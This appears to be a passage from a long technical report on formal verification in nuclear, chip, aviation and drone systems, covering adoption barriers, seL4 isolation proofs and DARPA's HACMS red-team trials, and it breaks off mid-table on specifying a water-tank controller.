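The operator, Ontario Hydro, first turned to formal specifications when it needed approval for code it had already written, and reconstructing the requirements was slow and expensive. *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) describes the 1990s redesign, in which engineers wrote the requirements as mathematical tables from the start. Each row of a table gives a condition and the required output. If one row gives "no shutdown" for pressures below 10 units and the next gives "shut down" for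 pressures above 10, neither row covers a pressure of exactly 10. Tools can catch such gaps by checking that every possible input falls in exactly one row. Nuclear engineers who are not logicians can still read the tables.

The main theorem compared the requirements with the software design:

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

IN describes how sensors turn physical quantities into numbers, SOF what the software does with those numbers, and OUT how the results act on the plant. Applying the three in order must have the same effect as REQ, the requirement. In one example, a sensor turns a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin into 3.4 volts, which becomes the number 2785 in the computer. The software then converts that number back to 500 kelvin. Engineers added tolerances where such rounding mattered.

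One of the two systems had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and about 40,000 lines of code, including comments. Across the redesign, engineers used the theorem prover PVS to verify roughly 70 percent of more than 200 blocks of the design. They argued the rest by hand, including much of the timing. They also repeated all the tool-supported work by hand, because nobody had shown that the tools were reliable enough to be the only evidence. The regulator then audited samples.

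The tools still helped, because engineers could rerun the proofs overnight whenever a document changed. Without formal verification, even a small change could require another expensive round of testing and review. Lawford and Wassyng still advise against using proof to cut testing, because a proof concerns a model rather than the real system that tests exercise.

In Britain, the engineering firm Atkins won the contract to analyse protection software for Hinkley Point C with MALPAS, a toolset that translates programs into a common language before analysing them. Modern Power Systems reported that the analysis would be the largest formal proof yet completed with MALPAS. Engineers had already used the toolset on protection software at Sizewell B and at Temelín in the Czech Republic.

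Finland uses formal methods more routinely, but on designs rather than code. Since 2008 the state research centre VTT has model-checked the logic diagrams of reactor control and protection systems. Pakonen (2021), in *Model-checking I&C logics*, counts 66 confirmed design issues by 2020. In a third of them, the system could act when it should not, for example by starting safety equipment without cause. Testers find it especially hard to rule out such actions. About 30 percent of the issues depended on the timing of events to the millisecond, and 27 percent involved improper or badly timed actions by an operator.

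One safety function used a high set point when the temperature was high and a low one when it returned to normal. The operator was supposed to be able to reset the function once the temperature was normal. The model checker found that if the operator pressed reset too early, the function could stay at the high set point after the temperature returned to normal. An operator would be unlikely to do this. The full model had 66 trillion reachable states, and the analysis took between 5 and 15 seconds. Pakonen acknowledges that the safety relevance of the 66 issues varies. The worst could have disabled a safety function or led to a leak of radioactive material.

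Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), puts the total number of issues found in Finnish nuclear and rail projects at over a hundred. *Formal safety assessment methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP* reports that VTT checked replacement control systems for two reactors dating from around 1980 and found contradictory commands and logic that froze.

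IEC 60880 (IEC, 2006) is the international standard for software that performs the most important nuclear safety functions, and it sets requirements for every stage from specification to operation. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), regulators from nine countries and their technical advisers accept formal evidence but give no fixed credit for using a formal method. A licensee must show what specific evidence the method produced, document the method's limits and compensate for them by other means. All the technical staff involved must be able to understand the notation, and there must be objective evidence that the method has already been used successfully on a comparable application.

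The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also warns that expertise is scarce and takes a large investment to acquire. *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods* (2025) likewise describes the skills as rare and often expensive.

### Floating-point arithmetic in processors

Processors store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium sometimes divided such numbers wrongly, because of missing entries in a table on the chip. Intel could not correct the circuit in chips it had already sold, and *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) puts the loss at $500 million.

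Testing had little chance of ruling out such an error, since two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ combinations. The circuit is complicated, but its specification is very short. The chip must return the exact mathematical result, rounded to the nearest number it can store. For example, a chip that stores three decimal digits must return 5.61 for 1.23 × 4.56, which is exactly 5.6088.

All the major chip makers adopted formal analysis for floating-point hardware after the Pentium bug, according to the *Report of the HPC Correctness Summit* (2017). At AMD, Seidel proved a multiplier correct in the theorem prover ACL2 and used model checking for part of its scheduling logic (*Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback*, 2011). The designers had optimised the circuit for low power without making it easier to verify. The proof work also revealed possible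 improvements.

Much of this work is now automatic. *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (2019) describes the practice at Centaur Technology, a smaller maker of Intel-compatible processors, which by then had been proving its arithmetic units correct for over a decade. A tool uses a solver to check whether the circuit's result can ever differ from the specification. About 10 percent of operations still needed human help, including square roots, division and some floating-point multiplication. For the hardest of these, engineers had to divide the problem into cases or find an invariant themselves.

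Multiplication remains hard for solvers in 2026. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) avoids the problem by using solvers only for the simpler operations and structured Lean proofs for the rest. Its circuits include one for BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware.

Chip makers still use simulation, in which engineers run a software model of the chip on sample inputs. In one Intel project, formal methods largely replaced simulation for the critical arithmetic units of the Core i7, but these units are only part of a processor. Centaur's arithmetic proofs, for example, covered only the block that executes instructions. Designers also test floating-point circuits by comparing their output with that of a trusted program, most often Berkeley SoftFloat.

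### Why proof took hold here

Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of selling the B method that companies adopt formal methods when a standard requires them, when a customer insists or when the methods make a task about ten times faster, and rarely for their own sake. The chip maker STMicroelectronics worked with Lecomte's team to derive circuits from proved specifications. The circuits passed their product tests and needed about as many gates as hand-made ones. But each design took tens of refinement steps and occupied the best specialists, and the technology never found a market.

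Formal proof suited railways, reactors and arithmetic units because their critical logic was small enough to prove and could be separated from everything else. The logic also changed slowly, so a proof stayed useful for years. Engineers could state the rules exactly, failures were very expensive, and a few large suppliers could spread the cost of proof over many sales or a plant's long life. Rail and nuclear assessors were also willing to accept proof as evidence. Chip makers had no such regulator, but the Pentium division bug of 1994 gave them a strong financial reason to use proof.

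Aviation comes closest to this combination, and Airbus and Dassault already use proof on some of their software. Other sectors have less of it. The car industry's safety standard recommends formal methods, but manufacturers update their software often and nobody has a complete rule for safe driving. A drug pump is small and its failures can kill, but the right dose depends on the patient, and many companies make pumps to their own designs. Water and power companies can state some limits exactly, such as the highest safe level in a tank, but each site tends to program its controllers differently, so a proof for one may not apply to the next.

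Sectors new to proof also lack precedents. If their regulators adopted the nuclear rule on prior use, the first supplier to submit a proof would have to find a comparable application in another industry.

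## Why most safety-critical software is still tested and not proved

In surveys, specialists in formal methods mostly blame the limited use of proof on a shortage of trained people, followed by tools that are awkward to use or do not scale to large systems. They seldom cite a lack of precedents first. The staffing and tool problems are real, but the surveys mostly reached people who already believe in proof. A manufacturer that has never tried it may see no profit in it.

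### What practitioners report

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol) put 30 questions to 170 leading experts and received 130 replies. One question listed 17 possible obstacles to wider industrial use, and each expert could choose up to 12. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) asked engineers and researchers, mainly in Europe and North America, to rate seven obstacles, and eventually collected 216 responses.

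For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people about proving that code meets its specification, and analysed 29 of the interviews. A 2013 study, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, covers 31 people at nine organisations in US aerospace, including Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration.

| Survey | Leading obstacles |
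|---|---|
| US aerospace, 2013 | Education (27 responses), tools (20), industrial environment (16) |
| Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Scaling to large systems, then skills and education |
| Garavel and colleagues | Engineers' lack of training (71.5 percent), limited and poorly maintained academic tools (66.9), poor fit with industrial design processes (66.9) |
| Brugger and colleagues | Expertise (19 of 29), slow automated tools (16), explaining results to non-experts (15) |

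Across the surveys, skills rank first among the obstacles, tools and scale second, and fit with existing ways of working third. Cost ranks surprisingly low. Only 26.9 percent of the experts in 2020 chose it, and it drew 6 responses in the aerospace survey. But the categories overlap, since a firm without skilled people has to pay to hire or train them. In the open interviews, 10 of 29 people brought up costs and benefits, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive".

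The surveys differ on maintenance. Twelve of the 29 interviewees complained about keeping proofs up to date as code changes, but Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated maintenance the least difficult of the seven obstacles. This is probably because their survey covered all formal methods, including model checkers, which engineers can often simply rerun after a change. Respondents who used theorem proving were more likely to rate maintenance as tough than those who used model checking.

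Regulators were also only a minor motive for using formal methods. Gleirscher and Marmsoler point out that safety standards do not require formal methods even at the highest integrity levels, and think regulators would be a stronger motive if the standards did. In the 2020 survey, 46.9 percent of the experts chose poor integration with certification as an obstacle.

All these samples lean towards enthusiasts. Only 36 of the 216 respondents had never applied formal methods in any field, and 17 of the 30 interviewees help to develop tools they use. A manager who considered proof and decided to pay for more testing would probably not appear in any of the surveys. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what makes proof hard than of why most firms never attempt it.

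### Formal tools on an electronic warfare codebase

*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, January 2026) describes how engineers without training in formal methods reacted to the tools. The researchers worked with a team at the defence company BAE Systems that maintains safety-critical applications in C++. The team already ran unit tests and commercial code scanners on every change. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work as part of a programme to make formal tools usable by ordinary developers.

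The engineers had little interest in tools that required a new specification language, which ruled out proof assistants. Model checkers were of limited use because the team lacked models of many components and found no tool that could derive them from C++. That left 13 tools. Li and colleagues examined six of them more closely, with an ordinary bug-finder for comparison.

Two of the six tools rely on contracts that programmers write into the code. In one, a five-line loop that added up the numbers from 0 to 9 needed seven lines of annotation, partly to establish that the loop would stop. The engineers were used to thinking in test cases and struggled with concepts such as the set of memory locations a function may change. Neither tool could handle code that included common libraries. The engineers also could not translate their documented requirements directly into contracts, because those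 requirements described the system as a whole.

The automatic tools did better, and a combination of tools covered every class of flaw the team cared about. But they produced more than 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of them in library code, and Li and colleagues do not say how many were real faults. On a small program with several known bugs, the ordinary bug-finder and one formal tool reported nothing. Three other tools gave 1, 3 and 17 warnings, and the one that gave 17 missed a memory leak that another caught.

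In the end, the engineers were mainly interested in tools that needed no manual effort. Such tools would give them, at best, the weak guarantee that certain runtime errors are absent. The engineers also wanted to verify their parsers, which read untrusted input, but Li and colleagues found no tool that could check an existing parser against a specification.

The report covers one team at one company, so it cannot show how common these difficulties are. Better tools would have solved some of them, such as the trouble with libraries. The missing requirements are a different kind of problem, because somebody has to decide what each function should do before any tool can check that it does it.

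### Who pays for a proof and who gains

Kleppmann's explanation is that, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. He adds that users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. A firm may therefore reject a proof that would be worthwhile for society.

Consider a firm that already sells a tested and approved product. Let P be the cost of a proof, and Q the cost of changing the firm's tools and having the altered product approved again. Let T be the cost of testing, and c the share of that testing that the regulator would waive in return for the proof. Finally, let B be the harm that the proof could be expected to prevent, and s the share of that harm that the firm would otherwise have to pay for. The firm gains only if

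P + Q < cT + sB.

In a hypothetical case, the proof costs $2 million, the change and new approval cost $1.5 million, and testing costs $4 million. The proof would prevent $5 million of harm, of which the firm would otherwise pay 20 percent. Society would gain from spending $3.5 million to prevent $5 million of harm, but the firm would save only $1 million. Even if AI made the proof free, the firm would still have to spend $1.5 million to save that $1 million. If the regulator also waived a quarter of the tests, the firm would save $2 million in total, which is more than the $1.5 million it would spend.

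The value of s depends on liability law and on whether anyone traces the harm to the software. One expert in the 2020 survey complained that the benefits of formal methods are hard to quantify when "companies get away with the consequences of their bad development". As for c, four people in the aerospace survey said they received no certification credit for formal methods, meaning that regulators did not accept a proof in place of other evidence. Three said certification authorities were reluctant to change.

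Of the experts surveyed in 2020, 58.5 percent thought formal methods profitable in the medium and long term, but only 15.4 percent thought them profitable immediately. A manager with a release date this year has to pay for the proof now and may have moved on before the maintenance savings arrive.

Even a firm that likes the idea of proof may find it hard to adopt. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations building safety-critical systems in Java, C or C++ cannot readily move to languages designed for proof, such as Dafny or Lean, without abandoning their existing modelling, testing and certification infrastructure.

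Having an older approved product raises Q further. The approval covers a particular design, and years of service have added evidence that the design works. Rewriting the software to make it provable gives up part of that evidence and may introduce new faults. One expert in the 2020 survey said that some military systems do surprisingly well without formal methods, but that nearly all of these are new variants of systems already in use. A firm can continue this way for decades, because a small change to tested code nearly always looks cheaper than a rewrite.

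Buyers can be just as cautious. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on software security, observes that operators of critical infrastructure can be extremely conservative about even urgent security patches because of strict uptime requirements. It also gives the example of miTLS, a verified library for encrypting internet connections that took ten years to develop. Few people use it, whereas the unverified OpenSSL is popular. Applications written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to work with miTLS because the two libraries have different functions.

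Shared software also has a free-rider problem. Proving OpenSSL correct would benefit everyone who relies on it, but most of the work would fall on its maintainers. Each company that uses the library can wait for another to pay for the proof.

### A shortage that feeds on itself

Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs on the scale of seL4, the verified operating-system core. Companies that cannot hire such people do not start verification projects. Few projects mean few jobs, so students choose other subjects and universities have less reason to teach formal methods. Half of the experts in the 2020 survey thought universities paid formal methods too little attention, and only 6.9 percent thought the level was right. Garavel and colleagues add that courses were shrinking at many universities, and that industry was moving many engineers with this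 expertise to other work, especially AI.

Retraining existing programmers is slow. Nine of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees said that proving software requires a different way of thinking from writing it, and 12 described the tools as hard to learn. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that the more experience respondents had with a type of formal method, the more they intended to use it, while those with no experience had little intention of starting. Some of this must be self-selection, since people who like a method use it more, but the finding is also consistent with lack of exposure reducing demand.

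Certification authorities can fall into the same loop. Three people in the aerospace survey said staff needed training in evaluating formal evidence. An authority that rarely receives proofs has little reason to pay for that training. An assessor who cannot judge a proof is unlikely to accept it in place of tests, so suppliers have little reason to submit one.

### The case that testing is enough

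In the 2020 survey, 37.7 percent of specialists thought it definitely or probably possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods. Fifteen comments named systems that people already trust, such as airplanes. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software.

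That record covers software that failed to meet its requirements and leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway after its software delayed the braking systems, as specified, because the landing gear had not yet met the conditions the software used to determine that the plane had landed. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as designed. A proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented any of these accidents. This strengthens the case for testing, because it suggests that proving certified aircraft code would save few lives.

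It is less clear why the approach works. Graydon and Holloway of NASA write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that would mean. Testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. The most critical aircraft functions must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. Rushby writes in *Aircraft Software Certification* that random testing can measure failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000, but that measuring one in a billion would take 114,000 years. Confidence must therefore also come from reviews, careful requirements and experience with similar designs.

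Current certification methods may not work as well for new kinds of aircraft system. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) warned that certification would get harder as systems interacted more and became more integrated. The methods' safety record also comes from accidents and offers little evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker may easily send an input that would occur by chance only once in a billion hours.

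Testing also takes a lot of effort. According to the National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), developers of dependable systems mostly use ordinary commercial methods, with far more reviews, documentation and testing. Even so, the US Air Force's F/A-22 fighter had been in development since 1986, and its avionics were reportedly still being redesigned in 2005 to make them more stable. Manufacturers of cheaper products, or of products that change every few months, are unlikely to spend as much on checking. In civil aviation, the best argument for proof is that it might provide the same safety for less money. Elsewhere, the choice may be between proof and much weaker testing.

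### What cheaper proof would and would not change

AI can already take over much of the work that put off the BAE Systems engineers. Wei and colleagues built a pipeline in which a language model writes Java from a plain-language description. Software then translates the program into formal models, checks them with three verification tools and returns any failures to the language model as instructions for the next attempt. The developer never has to read the formal models. All 15 runs, on three small robot controllers, ended with fully verified code, whereas none of 30 attempts without this feedback did. But Wei and colleagues still had to write 23 to 81 requirements for each robot, which they describe as a considerable effort.

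The shortage of proof writers should therefore ease first, along with the burden of annotation and maintenance. Firms and regulators will still need people who can judge what a theorem covers, though learning to read a specification is probably easier than learning to write a long proof. Scale is a harder problem, because large systems combine several languages, libraries and kinds of hardware. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that AI is making proofs abundant, but that proofs from different tools can rarely be combined. The field has dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of basics such as the C language, computer memory and programs that run at the same time. Galois proposes a common framework for these tools, but it sells formal-methods services and so has an interest in that solution.

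Cheaper proof would have much less effect on the other factors in the firm's decision. For products already on the market, the most important of these are probably certification credit and the cost of renewed approval, because they can cancel the benefit of even a free proof. Unclear requirements come next, since AI can help engineers write down what they want but cannot decide what that should be. Liability and free-riding are matters for governments, customers and funders.

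New products face fewer of these obstacles because they have no approval to lose and no old code to rewrite. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* likewise predicts that startups and new projects will adapt more easily than organisations that have legacy code or run critical infrastructure.

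## Choosing a component to prove and isolating it from the rest

A company with legacy code can start by proving one component and leave the rest as it is. It has to decide which component to choose and how to stop the unproved software around it from invalidating the proof.

### Which component to prove first

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards managed a military research programme, and one of the lessons they drew from it in *The HACMS program* (2017) is "Don't verify all code". They recommend proving software that engineers can build other trustworthy systems on, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography. They also advise against proving existing code, because whoever writes the proof has to work out what the code was meant to do.

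A good component to prove has the same features that made railway and reactor logic suitable for proof: it is small and stable, its rules are exact, and its failure would do a lot of harm. Ideally, many other parts also rely on it. Here is how four components of a camera drone compare.

| Component | Harm if it fails | What relies on it | Size | Changes | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel | Any program may fail | Every program | About 10,000 lines for a very small one | Rarely | Exact but long |
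| Radio parser | An attacker may take control | Everything that obeys radio commands | Small | When the message format does | Exact: accept valid messages and reject the rest |
| Flight controller | The drone crashes | The whole aircraft, but little other software | Medium | With each new airframe | Exact for limits such as a boundary, vague for flying well |
| Camera software | Lost pictures | Very little | Large, often with Linux underneath | Often | Vague |

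The kernel is the first component to prove, and a drone maker can usually adopt one that somebody else has proved. The radio parser, which decodes incoming messages, is next, because it is the first code to handle whatever an attacker sends. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that roughly 80 percent of publicly listed software vulnerabilities are related to parsing, a figure that probably relies on a broad definition of the term.

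Replacing an old parser is probably easier than proving it correct. Li and colleagues found several tools that generate a correct parser from a description of the format, but none that could check an existing parser. Collins Aerospace (2026) proposes using language models to write these descriptions, because people can inspect them more easily than code.

For the flight controller, a sensible start would be to prove the few functions with exact rules, such as keeping the drone inside a boundary. The camera software can stay unproved as long as its failures cannot spread to those functions.

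A team that considers only a component's size and whether its rules are exact will tend to choose components that are easy to prove. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) includes a proof that a small program blinks two lights correctly. That was a reasonable trial of a new tool, but a manufacturer could collect many such proofs and still leave its product's radio open to attack. A team should therefore decide which components to consider by how much harm a failure could cause and how much else relies on them, then use the other criteria to choose which of those to attempt now.

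### What an unproved neighbour can do

In 2011 the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage took over a car using a song file. According to Fisher and colleagues, the file played normally on a PC, but extra data in it overflowed a buffer in the car's CD player and let the researchers run their own code. The car's internal networks were all connected, so an attacker who controlled one computer could replace the software on the others. A company that chose which components to prove only by how much harm their failure could cause would probably have ignored the CD player.

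A proof about one program may not hold if another program on the same computer can overwrite its memory. Suppose a drone must stay within 500 metres of its operator, and its flight controller stores this limit as a 16-bit number. Engineers have proved that the controller never commands a position beyond the limit. The camera software stores each picture in the memory just before that number. If a picture is two bytes too long and both extra bytes are 255, the limit becomes 65,535 metres. The controller still compares distances correctly, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will keep the drone within 500 metres, because the proof assumed that no other program would change the limit.

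Processors have hardware that prevents this by checking each of a program's memory accesses against a table of the memory that the program may use. If the camera software's table has no entry for the controller's memory, the write fails. But the kernel fills in these tables, so a single kernel bug can remove the protection from every component. A kernel whose main purpose is to keep programs apart is called a separation kernel, and engineers can configure seL4 as one.

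### What the seL4 proofs cover

Programs on seL4 can reach memory and other resources only through capabilities. A capability is a token, held by the kernel, that identifies an object and the rights a program has over it. The designer's access policy sets out which components may affect which others.

The central theorem is functional correctness, which means that everything the kernel's C code does matches its specification. This rules out buffer overflows and many other common errors in the kernel. It doesn't show that a kernel with that specification keeps programs apart, so researchers also proved security theorems.

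Integrity means that a component cannot change anything the policy does not allow it to change. In simplified form, let W(c) be everything that component c may change. While c runs,

value of x afterwards = value of x before, for every x outside W(c).

A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that c can never gain more authority than the policy gives it. Confidentiality means that c cannot get information about other components without permission.

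In the drone, the 500-metre limit lies outside W(camera), so it stays at 500 even if an attacker has replaced all the camera software. Nobody has to analyse that software to know this. But if the policy lets the camera send messages to the controller, the camera can still send false ones, so the controller has to check them.

These theorems apply only to certain versions of the kernel. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with two later announcements. In 2026 the seL4 project completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. seL4's release notes (2026) for version 16 also report a proof for a RISC-V variant for mixed-criticality systems, which run critical and less critical real-time software together.

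| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | In progress | Not listed | Not listed |
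| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

On the Sabre Lite board, the proofs extend to the machine code. On other platforms, the compiler may have to be part of the trusted base. The usual compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and Heiser (2026) thinks it is likely to have bugs.

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since it finished the first proof in 2009. But it has found defects in the multicore versions, in support for virtual machines on Intel chips, in the code that starts the kernel and in assumptions about hardware. Version 16, for example, fixed a possible crash on 32-bit Arm that could occur if a program asked the kernel to clean up cached data for memory no longer in use. The proofs rely on assumptions about how the cache works.

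In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that downloading seL4 does not automatically give a developer an isolated system. The developer has to choose a verified configuration and give each component the right capabilities. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a drone computer with tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, far too many to set up by hand. The computer's developers drew a diagram of the components and their connections, and a tool generated the setup from the diagram, along with a proof that the two matched.

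### Hardware that components share

Many devices can write to memory directly, bypassing the tables that restrict programs. If the camera is such a device, faulty camera software could instruct it to overwrite the 500-metre limit. Many processors have a second set of tables to restrict devices, but none of seL4's verified configurations covers them. A drone maker has to set up that protection correctly and justify it separately, or prevent untrusted software from controlling such devices.

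Shared hardware can also leak secrets. Two programs that use the same cache affect each other's speed, so one may be able to work out what the other is doing by timing its own memory accesses. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing. Trustworthy Systems, the research group in Sydney that works on seL4, explains that such a proof holds only for the channels included in the hardware model. Its researchers reported at the seL4 Summit 2026 that they were still verifying a defence called time protection.

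Multicore processors are a more immediate problem, because much drone software needs more than one core. The existing multicore version of seL4 is unverified, and its locking can add around 50 percent overhead to important kernel operations. The Sydney group proposes running a separate kernel on each core instead. That would avoid the locks, but something would have to ensure that no two kernels controlled the same memory.

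### The HACMS quadcopter and helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, is the best-known test of this approach. Researchers developed their methods on a hobbyist quadcopter, and Boeing engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The programme also covered ground vehicles.

A red team of professional hackers first attacked the original vehicles, with six weeks and full access to the source code. It found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team told the quadcopter in flight to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the aircraft. It also gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere.

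In the first of three 18-month phases, the developers gave the quadcopter a slightly more powerful processor and moved its software onto a real-time operating system. They then replaced that operating system with a high-assurance one and rewrote much of the flight control and radio code in Ivory, a new language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message and would eventually act on any valid command that reached it. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and could not break in by radio.

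DARPA describes this as rewriting about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods", which makes the proof sound stronger than it was. Ivory guarantees that a program will not corrupt memory, but the program can still do the wrong thing.

The second phase added another processor, so that one computer flew the quadcopter and a separate mission computer handled communications and the camera. It also added unverified software, a camera application running on Linux. The mission computer used seL4 to keep Linux in one partition and the security-critical code in another. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way.

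This time the red team also received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as though it had already broken in. In one test it attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying, and destroyed the camera application but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

In the third phase, the developers added functions with proofs of full correctness. One kept the helicopter inside a set area, and another detected when it was on the ground. The developers also replaced some of the helicopter's flight control code with Ivory code. In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter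 continued to fly safely.

The programme assumed the hardware was correct and excluded radio jamming and much of communications security. Attackers had no physical access in the main tests, although the last demonstration included the infected USB stick and a camera that arrived with malware. No theorem covered the security of a whole vehicle, and the argument connecting the kernel's properties to the helicopter's safety remained informal.

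DARPA wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet hacked the system. However, Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, stated in its final report that vulnerabilities remained at the end, though it credited the developers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack". One aircraft left its permitted area because the specification did not match what the designers wanted. The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle hit obstacles, because its software had a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Some non-expert engineers believed that the tools guaranteed more than they did.

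The two accounts are compatible if DARPA means only that nobody has broken out of a partition or taken over an aircraft remotely. HACMS is good evidence that isolation can contain a determined attacker who already controls part of a system, but much weaker evidence that a vehicle built this way is secure overall, because a red team with six weeks may miss vulnerabilities.

### Retrofitting in steps

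Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, starting from its existing software. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* compares the process to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. The engineers first moved the software, unchanged, into a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, and then split it into parts.

| Step | Change to the mission computer | What an attacker in the camera software controls |
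|---|---|---|
| Before | One large application on Linux | Potentially the whole mission computer |
| 1 | The same software in one virtual machine on seL4 | Potentially everything in that virtual machine |
| 2 | Separate virtual machines for ground communications and the camera, and a separate network component | The camera's virtual machine, and the messages it may send |
| 3 | Communications, cryptography and mission management rewritten to run directly on seL4 | The same, but the code receiving the messages is smaller and safer |
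| 4 | A security review of the whole arrangement | The same, unless the review finds a mistake |

The first step adds no security by itself, but it gives the engineers a working system on the new kernel, which they can then divide. They left the camera and WiFi software on Linux because rewriting it would have taken more effort than it was worth. They also kept ordinary C code in the network component. An attacker who took over that component could only alter encrypted messages, and the cryptography component would reject the altered ones.

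That argument holds only if no path bypasses the cryptography component. An engineer can check this by crossing the component out on the system diagram and looking for any remaining route from the radio or camera to the flight computer. The quadcopter's design has none. If the WiFi driver also had a direct connection to the flight computer, an attacker could use it to send unauthenticated commands, even though a proof that the cryptography component worked correctly would still be true. The diagram also has to include maintenance ports and debugging interfaces, which are easy to forget because nobody uses them in flight.

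### From demonstrations to products

The seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025* (2025) says that the team behind the HACMS aircraft went on to lead CASE, a DARPA programme on designing security into new systems. Collins Aerospace now leads a team in PROVERS, the programme that also funded the BAE Systems trial. PROVERS runs for 42 months and has its own red team, according to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*.

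By September 2025, Collins had run the mission software for its small military drones on seL4. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that the software completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones and behaved as it had in an earlier flight demonstration. The test used a real processor board and simulated the rest of the aircraft. Two of the applications did not fit on one core, so they ran in the simulator until multicore support was ready.

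Cofer counts isolating software without changing its source code as a security benefit. In the first step of the helicopter retrofit, all the mission software on the board was in one virtual machine. The kernel limits what that software can reach outside the virtual machine, but an attacker who got in could still reach all the mission software. Collins planned to add a firewall, a network guard and a behaviour monitor in later phases.

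Work presented at the 2026 seL4 summit addressed other parts of the problem. Galois verified an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system. The usual advice is not to prove old code, but the schedule and budget left no room for a new driver. The proof used simplified stand-ins for kernel calls. A Kansas State University team is working with Collins to build tools that let AI agents write models, contracts and code for seL4 systems while people review the properties. The tools also generate monitors that check at run time whether interacting components meet their contracts.

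Two other projects use the kernel to change old systems gradually. DornerWorks is building a way to run existing satellite software in a virtual machine and move its applications out one at a time, so that operators have a complete working system after each move. ABB, which makes control equipment for energy and transport, has evaluated seL4 for running safety functions and less critical services on the same hardware. It hopes to update the services without having to recertify the safety functions.

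Cofer still saw barriers to adoption in defence and aerospace in July 2026, according to the abstract of his talk at CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026). DARPA is now funding trials that could show how large these barriers are. Its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months that will measure the cost, time and expertise formal methods require on military platforms already in operation. In smaller, 18-month projects, red teams will attack each system before and after engineers apply the tools.

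## Writing the specification and checking it

One of the HACMS aircraft left its permitted area because its specification did not match what the designers wanted. Neither isolation nor a better proof would have kept it inside. After choosing a component, engineers still have to express a physical danger as a formula about numbers in a computer, and then check whether the formula is right.

### From a hazard to a contract

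A more detailed version of the earlier water tank is 2,000 mm deep and fills through a valve. While the valve is open, the water rises by at most 2 mm a second. A sensor measures the level with an error of up to 15 mm. A controller reads the sensor once a second and can order the valve to close, which takes up to 30 seconds. The engineer has to choose the cut-off C, the reading at which the controller must give that order.

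| Step | For the tank |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Water runs over the rim |
| Safety requirement | The level stays below 2,000 mm |
| Assumptions about the environment | The water rises by at most 2 mm a second, and not at all once the valve is shut. The valve shuts within 30 seconds of the order. Every reading is within 15 mm of the true level, and a new one arrives each second. |
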